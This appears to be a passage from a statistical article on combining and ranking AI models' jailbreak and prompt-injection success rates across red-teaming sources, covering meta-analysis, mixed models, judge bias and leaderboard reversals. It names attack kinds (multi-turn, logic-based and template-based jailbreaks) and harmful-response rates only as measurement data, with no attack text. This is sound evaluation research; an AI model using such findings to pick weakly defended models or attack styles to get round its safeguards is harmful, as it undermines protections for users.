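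| 2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 1.23 to 2.70 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.75 to 1.64 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 2.24 to 4.91 |

Each log odds ratio has a variance of 0.04. The variance is approximately 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a and b are the numbers of successes and failures on A, and c and d are the numbers of successes and failures on B. If most attempts in a source fail, it therefore needs about 50 successes on each model to reach 0.04.

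There are two standard ways to describe how the sources relate to each other. If y is the log odds ratio that source i reports and e its sampling error, then

- common-effect model: y_i = θ + e_i. Every source estimates the same true difference, θ.
- random-effects model: y_i = μ + u_i + e_i. Each source has its own true difference, μ + u_i. These true differences follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² (tau squared).

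Both models weight each source by the inverse of its variance, which gives the most precise average. A source with sampling variance v_i gets a weight of 1/v_i under a common effect and 1/(v_i + τ²) under random effects. The five sources here are equally precise, so both averages are 0.48, an odds ratio of 1.62. The choice of model can matter more when sources differ in size. A source with a variance of 0.004 would count ten times as much as one with 0.04 under a common effect, but only 1.1 times as much under random effects with the τ² calculated below.

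#### Measuring the disagreement

Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from the common-effect average, each multiplied by its common-effect weight, w_i = 1/v_i:

Q = Σ w_i × (y_i − average)² = 1.628 / 0.04 = 40.7.

If all k sources shared one true difference, Q would be about k − 1, or 4. The chance of a value as high as 40.7 would be about 3 in 100 million, so the common-effect model is wrong for these data. The simplest estimate of τ², by DerSimonian and Laird, comes from the excess:

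τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw] = 36.7 / 100 = 0.367.

Analysts set τ² to zero if Q is below k − 1. Its square root, τ, is 0.61, so a source one standard deviation above the average has an odds ratio 1.8 times the typical one.

I² is the share of the observed variation that exceeds what sampling error would explain:

I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q = 36.7 / 40.7 = 90%.

I² depends on the size of the logs as well as on how much the true differences vary, though people often read it as a measure of the variation alone. With the same τ² and logs a tenth as large, I² would be about 48%. With logs a hundred times as large, it would be 90% even if τ were only 0.06, a variation of 6% in the odds ratio that few people would care about. τ and the prediction interval below are better guides to the variation.

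### Three intervals and three conclusions

| Interval | Calculation | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common effect | 0.48 ± 1.96 × 0.089 | 1.36 to 1.93 |
| Random effects, Hartung-Knapp | 0.48 ± 2.78 × 0.285 | 0.73 to 3.57 |
| Prediction, for a new source | 0.48 ± 3.18 × 0.670 | 0.19 to 13.6 |

The common-effect interval uses a standard error of √(1/Σw). It excludes 1, so an analyst who stopped there would report that A is less safe. As Deeks and colleagues note, the result can be interpreted even if the sources don't share one true difference. It then describes the average difference in these five sources, much as the fixed-list estimand describes a particular list of models. The report would therefore be true of these five sources on average, but the result gives no information about others.

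The Hartung-Knapp interval is for μ, the average over a wider population of sources like these. Its standard error is the square root of

Σ w*(y − μ)² / [(k − 1) × Σw*], with w* = 1/(v + τ²),

and it uses the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom because five sources give only a rough idea of how much sources vary. (With the usual 1.96, the interval would be 0.92 to 2.83.) It includes 1, so these data don't establish that A is less safe on average in that population.

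The prediction interval is the range in which the true difference in a new, similar source is likely to fall. It is wider because it includes the variation between sources as well as the uncertainty about the average:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), here with k − 2 = 3 degrees of freedom.

If attacks succeed 5% of the time on B in a new source, the interval allows a rate on A from 1% to 42%. These five logs are therefore a poor basis for predicting which model will do better in the next test. The choice of degrees of freedom doesn't change this. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a guide to its review software, describes a version with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives an interval of 0.25 to 10.4.

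Even medical reviewers have often ignored variation between studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use random effects. In 26 of them, I² was above 25% and the reviewers did not justify their choice.

### Difficulties with red-teaming data

Few sources will have tested the same two models, and five are too few to estimate τ² well. In the example, a standard 95% interval for τ² runs from about 0.11 to 3.3. Having only two sources is much worse. Although sources 1 and 2 agree fairly well, the Hartung-Knapp interval for the pooled effect from those two alone would be 0.31 to 14. If two sources happened to report nearly identical results, the same formula would give far too narrow an interval, so it is sensible to calculate the common-effect interval as well and report the wider one.

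Published results often lack the information needed for the first stage. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. An analyst can reconstruct a simple standard error from the counts, but needs the log to account for repeated prompts or attackers.

#### Zero successes

If attacks succeed on only one of the two models, the odds ratio is zero or infinite. If no attack succeeds on either, as in FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the source contributes nothing to the pooled odds ratio, even though it shows that such attacks are rare on both models.

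A common fix for zero counts is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's results, but this can create a spurious difference between the models. Suppose a source made 100 attempts on A and 10,000 on B, and all of them failed. The adjusted odds of success are 0.5/100.5 for A and 0.5/10,000.5 for B, which gives an odds ratio of about 100. The variance would be large, so the source would get little weight, but several such sources could still bias the average.

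The Mantel-Haenszel method works better when successes are rare. Peto's method needs no adjustment for zero counts and performs well when successes are very rare. But Deeks and colleagues warn that it can be biased when the groups differ in size or the effect is large, and both are common in red-teaming logs.

#### Shared prompts and judges

The formulas treat sources as independent, but many sources use the same public prompts. If shared prompts caused a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the five log odds ratios, the common-effect standard error would be 0.155 instead of 0.089.

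A shared judge is a more serious problem. Suppose all five sources used a judge that mistakes model A's long refusals for compliance. Every log odds ratio would be too high, and since the sources would share the error, neither Q nor τ² would reveal it. The analyst could regrade the responses with a different judge or, if that isn't possible, repeat the meta-analysis with only one source for each judge.

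#### Selective publication

Researchers are more likely to publish a striking vulnerability than a failed attack. If this raises the rates for both models equally, the comparison may still be valid. But suppose A and B are equally safe on average, τ is 0.6, and each source has a sampling variance of 0.04. If researchers published only the results that showed A to be significantly less safe, the published odds ratios would average about 2.2.

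Selection can also occur within a source. In the experiments by Maple and colleagues, the success rate of an attack's best single configuration was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that at least one configuration broke. Researchers who choose a configuration because it works well on A, then run only that one on B, will probably make A look worse than it is. Leaving out each source in turn can show whether the result depends on any one of them, but it won't reveal unpublished sources.

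### Models that no source compared directly

A source that tested only one model provides no difference between models to combine, so analysts can use it to compare models only if they assume that the source would have produced the same rates as the others. It can still help estimate how strong a prompt is or how much a model's results vary.

If two models appear in different sources alongside a third, network meta-analysis can compare them indirectly. Suppose one source compares P with C and another compares Q with C. Then

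log odds ratio of P to Q = log odds ratio of P to C − log odds ratio of Q to C.

The variances add up, so if each source has a variance of 0.04, the indirect comparison has a variance of 0.08. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) explains that subtracting differences in this way preserves the comparison within each trial. It warns against separately pooling all the results for P and all those for Q while ignoring C. A full network meta-analysis combines direct and indirect comparisons for many models at once.

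An indirect comparison of P and Q through C requires transitivity. The sources that compare P with C must resemble those that compare Q with C, on average, in everything that affects the differences between models. C must also be the same in both sets of sources, which is doubtful if C is a hosted model that ran behind a filter in one set and without one in the other.

Chaimani and colleagues suggest asking whether one trial could have included all the treatments. They give the example of a network of chemotherapy drugs that fails this test because some drugs suit only an early stage of cancer and one suits only a later stage. The three models that could not process images in the 2026 indirect prompt injection competition are a similar case.

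#### A case where transitivity fails

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 363 harmful scenarios in US English and Mexican Spanish, each with and without an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the responses were, from 1 to 5. Any rating above 1 counted as a success, so the rates below are shares of ratings.

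| Model | English | Spanish | Odds ratio to Claude, English | Odds ratio to Claude, Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | 3.6 | 4.3 |

If one laboratory had tested only Pixtral and Claude, in Spanish, and another only Qwen and Claude, in English, the indirect odds ratio of Pixtral to Qwen would be 3.66/3.56, or 1.03. The two models would look equally vulnerable, but the direct odds ratio is 2.25 in English and 0.85 in Spanish, so the indirect result is wrong for both languages.

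Claude's rate hardly changes between languages, so comparing the two laboratories' results for Claude would not have revealed the problem. If some sources had also compared Pixtral with Qwen directly, the analyst could have checked whether the direct and indirect results agreed, a property called coherence. Without such sources, the analyst has to know in advance that language matters and check that language is balanced across the network.

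Statisticians disagree about how to state these requirements. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, 2024) traces a dispute over the usual list of assumptions, to which transitivity was added later. But however the requirements are stated, a comparison through Claude fails here because the difference between Claude and the other models depends on the language.

### Explaining why sources differ

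Meta-regression tries to explain the variation between sources by adding a feature of each source, x, to the random-effects model:

y_i = β₀ + β₁ × x_i + u_i + e_i.

Suppose sources 1, 2 and 5 in the invented example used single-turn attacks and sources 3 and 4 used multi-turn ones. The average odds ratio is 2.46 for single-turn attacks and 0.86 for multi-turn attacks, and Q falls from 40.7 to 7.6 once the meta-analysis accounts for this difference. This could mean that A is less safe only against single-turn attacks.

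But there are only ten ways to split five sources into groups of three and two, so an irrelevant feature that splits them this way at random has a 10% chance of putting the three highest results in one group. If the analyst tried five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. And if sources 3 and 4 also used a different judge, the regression can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the number of turns.

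Adding every feature to the regression makes this worse. With four features and an intercept, the regression has five coefficients, which can usually fit the results of five sources perfectly, even if none of the features matters. Meta-regression therefore can't show which feature matters when the sources differ in everything. Deeks and colleagues caution that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate the causes of variation reliably. Comparisons within a source are much more informative. If one source used both kinds of attack with the same judge, the analyst can use it to check whether the gap between A and B depends on the number of turns.

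### A logistic mixed model

With the individual attempts from each log, the analyst can fit one model to all of them and skip the separate summaries. A suitable starting point is a logistic mixed model, a type of generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). For an attempt on model m with prompt p in source s,

log odds of success = α_s + β × class + u_m + v_p + z_ms.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| α_s | Level of source s, which reflects its judge, attackers and rules |
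| β | Difference between the two classes of model |
| u_m | How far model m departs from its class |
| v_p | Strength of prompt p |
| z_ms | How far model m departs from its usual result in source s |

The last three terms are random effects, so the analyst estimates how much they vary instead of treating each value as an unrelated quantity. The last term, the model-by-source interaction z, corresponds to τ² in a meta-analysis. The difference between two models varies across sources with twice the variance of z, so a τ² of 0.367 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43 for z. Leaving out z would be like using the common-effect model and would make the intervals too narrow.

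Giving each source its own freely estimated level, α_s, restricts the analysis to differences between models within the same source. Sources that tested only one model therefore add no information about these differences. Many analysts would make α_s a random effect too, but the estimates would then depend partly on comparisons between sources. If organisations with strict judges mostly test closed models, for example, the estimates for those models would include part of the effect of the judges' strictness.

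Comparing classes of models also requires a class-by-source term. Without it, the estimated gap between open-weight and closed models is the same for every source, even if only some sources ran the closed models behind filters. Even with this term, β can't be estimated precisely from only a few models per class.

The model needs no adjustment for zero successes because it uses the probability of each result directly. However, β describes the odds ratio for a given prompt, which is further from 1 than the odds ratio over all prompts. If prompt strengths have a standard deviation of 1.74, as Ford and colleagues found, an odds ratio of 2 for a given prompt becomes about 1.6 overall. The analyst should use the fitted model to calculate each AI model's success rate on the same target mix and report those rates.

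#### What NIST and UK AISI recommend

These methods are still uncommon in AI evaluation. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested GLMMs on the results of 22 models on three capability benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The GLMMs gave similar estimates to simple averages for performance on the wider population of similar questions, but with narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, though the fitted model offers some ways to check them.

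A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacies task. They were fairly consistent on each table-reading question but did much better on some than others, while the logical-fallacies questions differed less but models were less consistent on each. Separating the two kinds of variation in a red-teaming log would help to predict how ASR@N grows with N.

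*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents UK AISI's software for a Bayesian version of this method, designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The software uses partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards its group's average, especially when the estimate is based on little data. This guards against overreacting to an extreme result from a small log. In the five-source example, partial pooling would reduce source 5's log odds ratio from 1.2 to 1.13. If source 5 had a tenth as much data, the reduction would be to about 0.83.

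Complete overlap between two models' intervals does not support the conclusion that the models are equivalent, though Luettgau and colleagues suggest it does. With very little data, the intervals for a safe and an unsafe model could both cover almost the whole range. A better test is whether an interval for the difference between the models excludes every difference large enough to matter.

A Bayesian analysis also requires prior distributions, which describe what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. With few sources, the prior can determine the result. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) simulated two models on three tasks. Model B was slightly better than model A on the smallest task and equal to it on the others. A conventional bootstrap interval for the difference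 between the models, computed by resampling the questions, included zero, while their Bayesian analysis correctly favoured B.

But under their prior, B's expected score was already 52.5% and A's was 50%. The Bayesian estimate of B's lead was about 1.3 points, and it would still have been about 1.2 if B had scored exactly the same as A on every task. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with different priors, including one that is the same for both models.

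#### Mixed models of real attacks

Researchers have used mixed models on red-teaming data, though usually within a single study. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), the English-only predecessor of the multilingual study, reports a standard deviation of 1.92 between prompts and 0.66 between participants on the log-odds scale. A prompt one standard deviation stronger than average therefore had about seven times the odds of success of an average one. If the prompts for two sources were chosen separately, differences between the prompts alone could make the sources' success rates very different.

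The instructions that organisers give to red teamers also vary. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a GLMM to 20,812 simulated results on five models. Adding the identity of the target model raised the variance of the predictions from 0.228 to 0.293, while adding the instruction template and risk domain raised it to 0.243. The target therefore added about four times as much variance as the template and domain. The paper concludes that instructions matter nearly as much as the target, but both totals include the same 0.228 from the other effects in the model.

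By contrast, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models using a separate test for each pair, with no correction for multiple tests. Of the 21 pairs, 14 differed significantly. If the models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce about one significant difference, so most of the differences are probably real. But the tests treat the 250 results for each model as independent and don't estimate how much prompts vary, so they provide little evidence of how the models would rank on new prompts.

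The mixed model in the multilingual study included an interaction between model and language, which plays much the same role as the model-by-source term. Switching to Spanish multiplied the odds of success on Pixtral by an estimated 0.38, with no clear change for Claude. Averaged over both languages, Pixtral had a higher success rate (41.2%) than Qwen (33.4%), but in Spanish Qwen's rate was higher.

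The evidence for that reversal is weaker than Ford and colleagues suggest. They analysed 52,272 ratings of only 5,808 responses, each rated nine times. Their model has random effects for prompts and raters but none for individual responses, so it overstates how independent the nine ratings of a response are. If the nine raters always agreed, the standard error of the 3.6-point gap in Spanish would be about 2.5 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 19-point gap in English or the 23-point change between the languages. Ford and colleagues are therefore right that the comparison depends on the language group, but it is less certain that Qwen is the more vulnerable model in Spanish.

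The two languages also had different raters. Ford and colleagues point out that if the Spanish-speaking raters had simply been stricter or more lenient, both models' rates should have moved in the same direction. The two groups might still have judged some kinds of content differently, and Pixtral and Qwen may produce those kinds in different amounts.

### Does an average over different sources mean anything?

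As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal meta-analysis that compares models' attack success rates across sources. Researchers use the method for other questions about language models. For example, *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system of AI agents that automates meta-analysis, combined studies of how persuasive language models are. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) lists "AI benchmark meta-analysis" among its keywords, but groups benchmark prompts by meaning and doesn't combine success rates.

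One reason for the gap is that some researchers object to pooling in principle. *SoK* found that definitions, threat models and criteria for success vary widely between studies of prompt security. Ulurmak and Kurban declined to pool results for this reason, and also avoided comparing numbers between papers when differences in protocol changed the estimand. On this view, averaging a hijacking rate with a jailbreaking rate is meaningless because they measure different things.

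This objection is decisive against averaging raw success rates but weaker against averaging differences between models, because a difference can persist even when the rates change greatly. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the average success rate on Llama 2 was more than four times as high under one judge as under another. But the odds ratio of Vicuna to Llama 2 was 8.1 under two of the judges and 2.2 under the third. Anyone who pooled these results would have good reason to think that Vicuna was more vulnerable, but would be unsure by how much.

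When the differences point in opposite directions, as in the five-source example, the objection mostly holds for the average. An odds ratio of 1.62 describes a typical source only if the five are a fair sample of some population people care about, and nobody samples red-teaming sources at random. The inverse-variance weights also reflect how much data each source has, not how relevant its attacks are. A company worried about email hijacking should rely on the source that tested it, even if that source is small.

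The analysis is still useful in that case, because τ² and the prediction interval show that a result from one source can't be assumed to hold in another. A narrative review might describe the same five sources as "mostly" finding A less safe. Sources that differ in their methods can also give unusually strong evidence when they agree. If the five log odds ratios had been 0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, the estimate of τ² would be zero and the prediction interval for the odds ratio would run from 2.0 to 3.6. The more the sources differed in judges, prompts and attackers, the less likely it would be that a shared error explained their agreement.

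## Ranking reversals documented in machine-learning benchmarks

A meta-analysis estimates a difference with an interval around it, but published comparisons of models usually rank them. Rankings have a longer history in general machine-learning benchmarks than in red teaming, and researchers have reanalysed several of these benchmarks to see how easily the order changes while the models stay the same.

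### Choice of tasks

Many benchmarks average a model's scores over several tasks, so the winner depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined this in *The Benchmark Lottery* using SuperGLUE, then a standard test made up of eight language tasks. They recalculated the average scores of about 55 models for every possible subset of four tasks. The 70 subsets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top few models.

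Counting winners doesn't distinguish a clear reversal from a swap between two nearly equal models. Because most of the 55 models were variants of similar designs, many of the swaps were probably between models that were nearly tied. The study is better evidence that SuperGLUE couldn't identify a single best model than that different models were clearly best at different tasks.

*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), a study of time-series classification, looks for small sets of tasks that preserve the ranking on a larger set. This can reduce the amount of testing needed, but a small set that reproduces the full ranking also reproduces any errors in that ranking.

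### Difficulty and form of the questions

Binette and Reiter report a ranking reversal on a benchmark of 494 instructions about formatting text. They divided the instructions into three equal groups by difficulty, based on how well a range of language models followed them, and ignored the hardest group because open models almost always failed on it.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
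| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |

Llama leads overall if more than 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral leads otherwise. With about 165 questions per group, and treating the two models' results as independent, Llama's 8-point lead on easy questions is 2.0 standard errors and Mistral's 9-point lead on hard ones is 1.7, so neither lead is certain. The gap shifts by 17 points from easy to hard questions, which is 2.5 standard errors. The evidence that the gap depends on difficulty is therefore stronger than the evidence that each model really wins one group. But Binette and Reiter chose this pair as an illustration, and the most striking of many possible pairs will often look significant by chance.

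The wording of a prompt can also change how models rank. Binette and Reiter cite two earlier studies in which the ranking of language models depended on which of several equivalent prompt templates the testers used.

In red teaming, the form of a request can change the order by much more. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages, using plain harmful requests and two kinds of attack. English ranked as the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under a logic-based attack. Telugu went from third least safe to safest. On one set of 200 requests, the average rates of unsafe responses were:

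| Language | Plain requests | Logic-based attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 7% | 58% |
| Telugu | 32% | 29% |

The gaps of 24 and 29 points are far too large to be due to the choice of requests, but they come almost entirely from the four open-weight models. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear difference between the two languages in either column.

Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand attacks better in languages they know well. Their scoring supports this explanation, because they labeled invalid responses separately and did not count them as unsafe. In Telugu, the smaller Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 47.5% of plain requests but only 19% under the attack, probably because it didn't understand the attack. Telugu may therefore look safe under attack partly because the weaker models can't produce a usable answer.

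The same data contain a reversal between two models, which the paper doesn't discuss. These are the rates of unsafe responses in English:

| Requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set (200), plain | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| First set, template-based attack | 94.5% | 47.5% |
| Second set (520), plain | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Second set, template-based attack | 82.1% | 54.0% |

The smaller model is safer without an attack and much less safe with one. On the first set, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors without an attack and 12 with one. On the second set, the gap without an attack is only 1.9 standard errors, but it also favors the smaller model, which makes it less likely that the example was just a lucky choice. Atil and colleagues compared the two models across all languages and conditions together and concluded that the larger one is safer (p = 0.04). Someone worried about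 ordinary users who ask harmful questions in English would choose the wrong model on that basis.

### A few influential data points

Binette and Reiter define a rank reversal as an evaluation ordering two models differently from their true performance. This is stricter than requiring only that two evaluation methods disagree, since we often don't know which method is wrong. They demonstrate a reversal with two simple models that predict house prices in 20,640 areas of California. Over all the areas, the typical error is about $74,000 for a decision tree and $200,000 for a linear regression.

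They then drew 2,000 areas at random and compared the models by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model without one data point and tests it on that point. In 50,000 simulations, cross-validation chose the worse model, the linear one, about 75% of the time. Most of the linear model's true error comes from a few unusual areas where it predicts prices in the negative millions of dollars, and most samples missed those areas. A red-teaming log could mislead in the same way if a model's failures are rare but enormously damaging.

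#### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a score θ_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly.

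In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. (The paper contradicts itself about which one led. It must have been the January 2024 version, because the two votes were losses by the November 2023 version to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing a model's losses can only help it.) Results for other datasets were:

| Dataset | Votes removed | Share |
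| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The shares exaggerate the contrast because the share of votes needed to overturn an equally significant lead shrinks as the dataset grows. In a contest of n votes between two equal models, the margin of victory has a standard error of about √n votes. Overturning a lead of two standard errors would therefore take about 116 of 3,355 votes (3.5%), but 480 of 57,477 (0.8%). Two votes is far below 480, so the top two models in Chatbot Arena were effectively tied. A confidence interval for the difference between them would have shown this without a search for influential votes.

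The search is more useful for finding which votes affect the ranking. Removing an attacker or a family of prompts from a red-teaming log and recalculating the ranking would show whether the order depends on that attacker's successes or those prompts.

Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's stability to its expert judges and carefully written questions. But expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because changing the ranking still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgments (1.67%) when a language model was the judge. MT-bench also compared only six models, some much weaker than GPT-4, whereas Chatbot Arena had many models close together at the top.

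### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also raise its rank by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers do this privately. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site.

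To measure the effect, they submitted the same small vision model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The intervals were about 21 points on either side, so the 17-point gap is well within sampling error, as expected for identical models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in user preference.

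Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of choosing among versions, but their summary and main text give inconsistent figures for it. A simpler estimate uses the intervals, which imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical versions and published only the highest score, that score would be about 22 points too high on average. The same problem would arise if a developer commissioned several red-teaming exercises and released only the most favourable log.

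Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the site's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the organisers listed only 47 as retired. A retired model is never compared directly with models added later, so its position relative to them must be inferred through a chain of shared opponents. That inference requires an assumption much like transitivity in network meta-analysis.

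### Aggregation rules

Two rules can rank the same results differently. Some leaderboards use the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Huang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that adding many slightly weaker copies of a model can raise its mean win rate.

Suppose A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. Their mean win rates are 67% and 33%. Now someone adds three models that always finish just behind B:

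| Task | Order of finish | A's win rate | B's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, three copies | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | A, B, three copies | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | B, three copies, A | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | | 67% | 83% |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B on two of the three tasks. Sampling error didn't cause this reversal. A red-teaming leaderboard that ranks models by how many others they outperform would have the same weakness if one developer entered many versions of a model. Comparing average success rates avoids this problem, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are in the table.

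A combined score can also change with the size of the test set. Binette and Reiter compared two systems for grouping 400 photographs of 40 people, using the F-score, which combines precision (the share of proposed matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches found). On all the photographs, system A scored 0.87 and system B scored 0.73. But when they tested the systems on photographs of only ten people at a time, B scored higher in 66% of 20,000 simulations.

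The full set has about 2.3 pairs of photographs that show the same person for every 100 pairs that show different people, while a set of ten people has 10 for every 100. False matches are therefore rarer relative to true matches in the small set, which makes the system that produces more of them look better than it would on the full set. The small set is an unbiased sample of people, but the F-score depends on pairs, and the sample of pairs is biased.

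### When more tasks don't help

An agent's score depends on both its underlying model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues measured how much scaffolds, tasks and benchmarks affect rankings. Their main dataset has 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They count each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model.

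The benchmark analysis used a logistic mixed model similar to the one for red-teaming logs, with benchmarks in place of sources. The table gives the estimated standard deviation of each component, in log odds.

| Component | Standard deviation | What it does to the order of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 0.78 | The difference that the ranking is meant to show |
| Benchmark | 2.45 | Nothing, if all models take the same benchmarks |
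| Task | 2.41 | Nothing, if all models take the same tasks |
| Scaffold | 0.79 | Nothing, if all models use the same scaffolds |
| Benchmark × scaffold | 0.69 | Nothing, under the same conditions |
| Task × scaffold | 1.03 | Nothing, under the same conditions |
| Task × model | 0.88 | Adds error that shrinks with more tasks |
| Benchmark × model | 0.52 | Adds error that shrinks with more benchmarks |
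| Model × scaffold | 0.36 | Adds error that shrinks with more scaffolds |
| Benchmark × model × scaffold | 0.55 | Adds error that shrinks with more of either |

The logistic model also has a fixed residual variance of π²/3, or 3.29, for the randomness of single attempts. Differences between models account for only about 3% of the total variance. Most of the rest comes from differences in difficulty among benchmarks and tasks, which cancel out if every model faces the same ones.

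Hardy and colleagues define reliability as the model variance divided by the sum of the model variance and the error variance. For n_b benchmarks with n_i tasks each and n_a scaffolds, the error variance is

σ²(benchmark × model)/n_b + σ²(model × scaffold)/n_a + σ²(benchmark × model × scaffold)/(n_b n_a) + σ²(task × model)/(n_b n_i) + 3.29/(n_b n_i n_a).

Only the last two terms contain n_i, so adding tasks doesn't change the first three. Putting the estimates from the table into the formula gives the approximate results below. The last column is the chance that a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order, assuming normal distributions.

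| Design | Reliability | Right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, 50 tasks | 0.44 | 73% |
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, 450 tasks | 0.46 | 74% |
| 1 benchmark, 1 scaffold, unlimited tasks | 0.46 | 74% |
| 9 benchmarks, 1 scaffold, 50 tasks each | 0.75 | 83% |
| 9 benchmarks, 2 scaffolds, 50 tasks each | 0.84 | 87% |

Spreading 450 tasks over nine benchmarks is therefore much better than putting them all in one. The same is probably true of red teaming, where a thousand more prompts against one simulated mailbox would do little to show how models compare in other settings.

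Hardy and colleagues also analysed each benchmark separately. The reliability of the model ranking varied from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited number of tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, unlimited tasks would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153, because which models did well depended strongly on the scaffold.

The figures for single benchmarks are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings on Online-Mind2Web at 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. They add that reliability depends on which models are tested. If all the models are close in ability, even a good benchmark will have low reliability.

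Adding tasks helps when the task terms are the largest part of the error, as they would be with nine benchmarks, two scaffolds and only two tasks per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of tests.

### Rankings that held

Hardy and colleagues' data also contain very stable rankings. For complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, reliability within a benchmark is between 0.94 and 0.99. A ranking of systems should count any advantage a model gets from its scaffold, which would be an error in a ranking of models. A company that will use a model in the tested scaffold can therefore trust the order far more than one that will build its own scaffold.

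Choosing tasks of medium difficulty also makes rankings more reliable, because tasks that all models pass or all models fail don't help rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared rankings on small sets of tasks with rankings on the full benchmarks. For random sets, the rank correlation was fairly high on average but fell as low as −0.19. For sets of medium-difficulty tasks, it never fell below 0.56, and that minimum came from a science benchmark with only a handful of such tasks.

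Rankings can also hold on new benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by estimated general ability, after adjusting for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, and compared this ranking with results on four benchmarks outside their data. On average, the two orders agreed on about 89% of model pairs, compared with 73% when models were ranked by a simple average of scores. But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements over the simple average was statistically significant by itself.

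In these cases, the differences between the models were large relative to the error, and the change in the test affected the models similarly. The same is true of the most stable results in red teaming, such as the low success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in both the 2026 competition and its replay. Rankings were much less stable when the models had similar scores or when the change favoured some of them, as a change of scaffold often does.

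### Reporting an order

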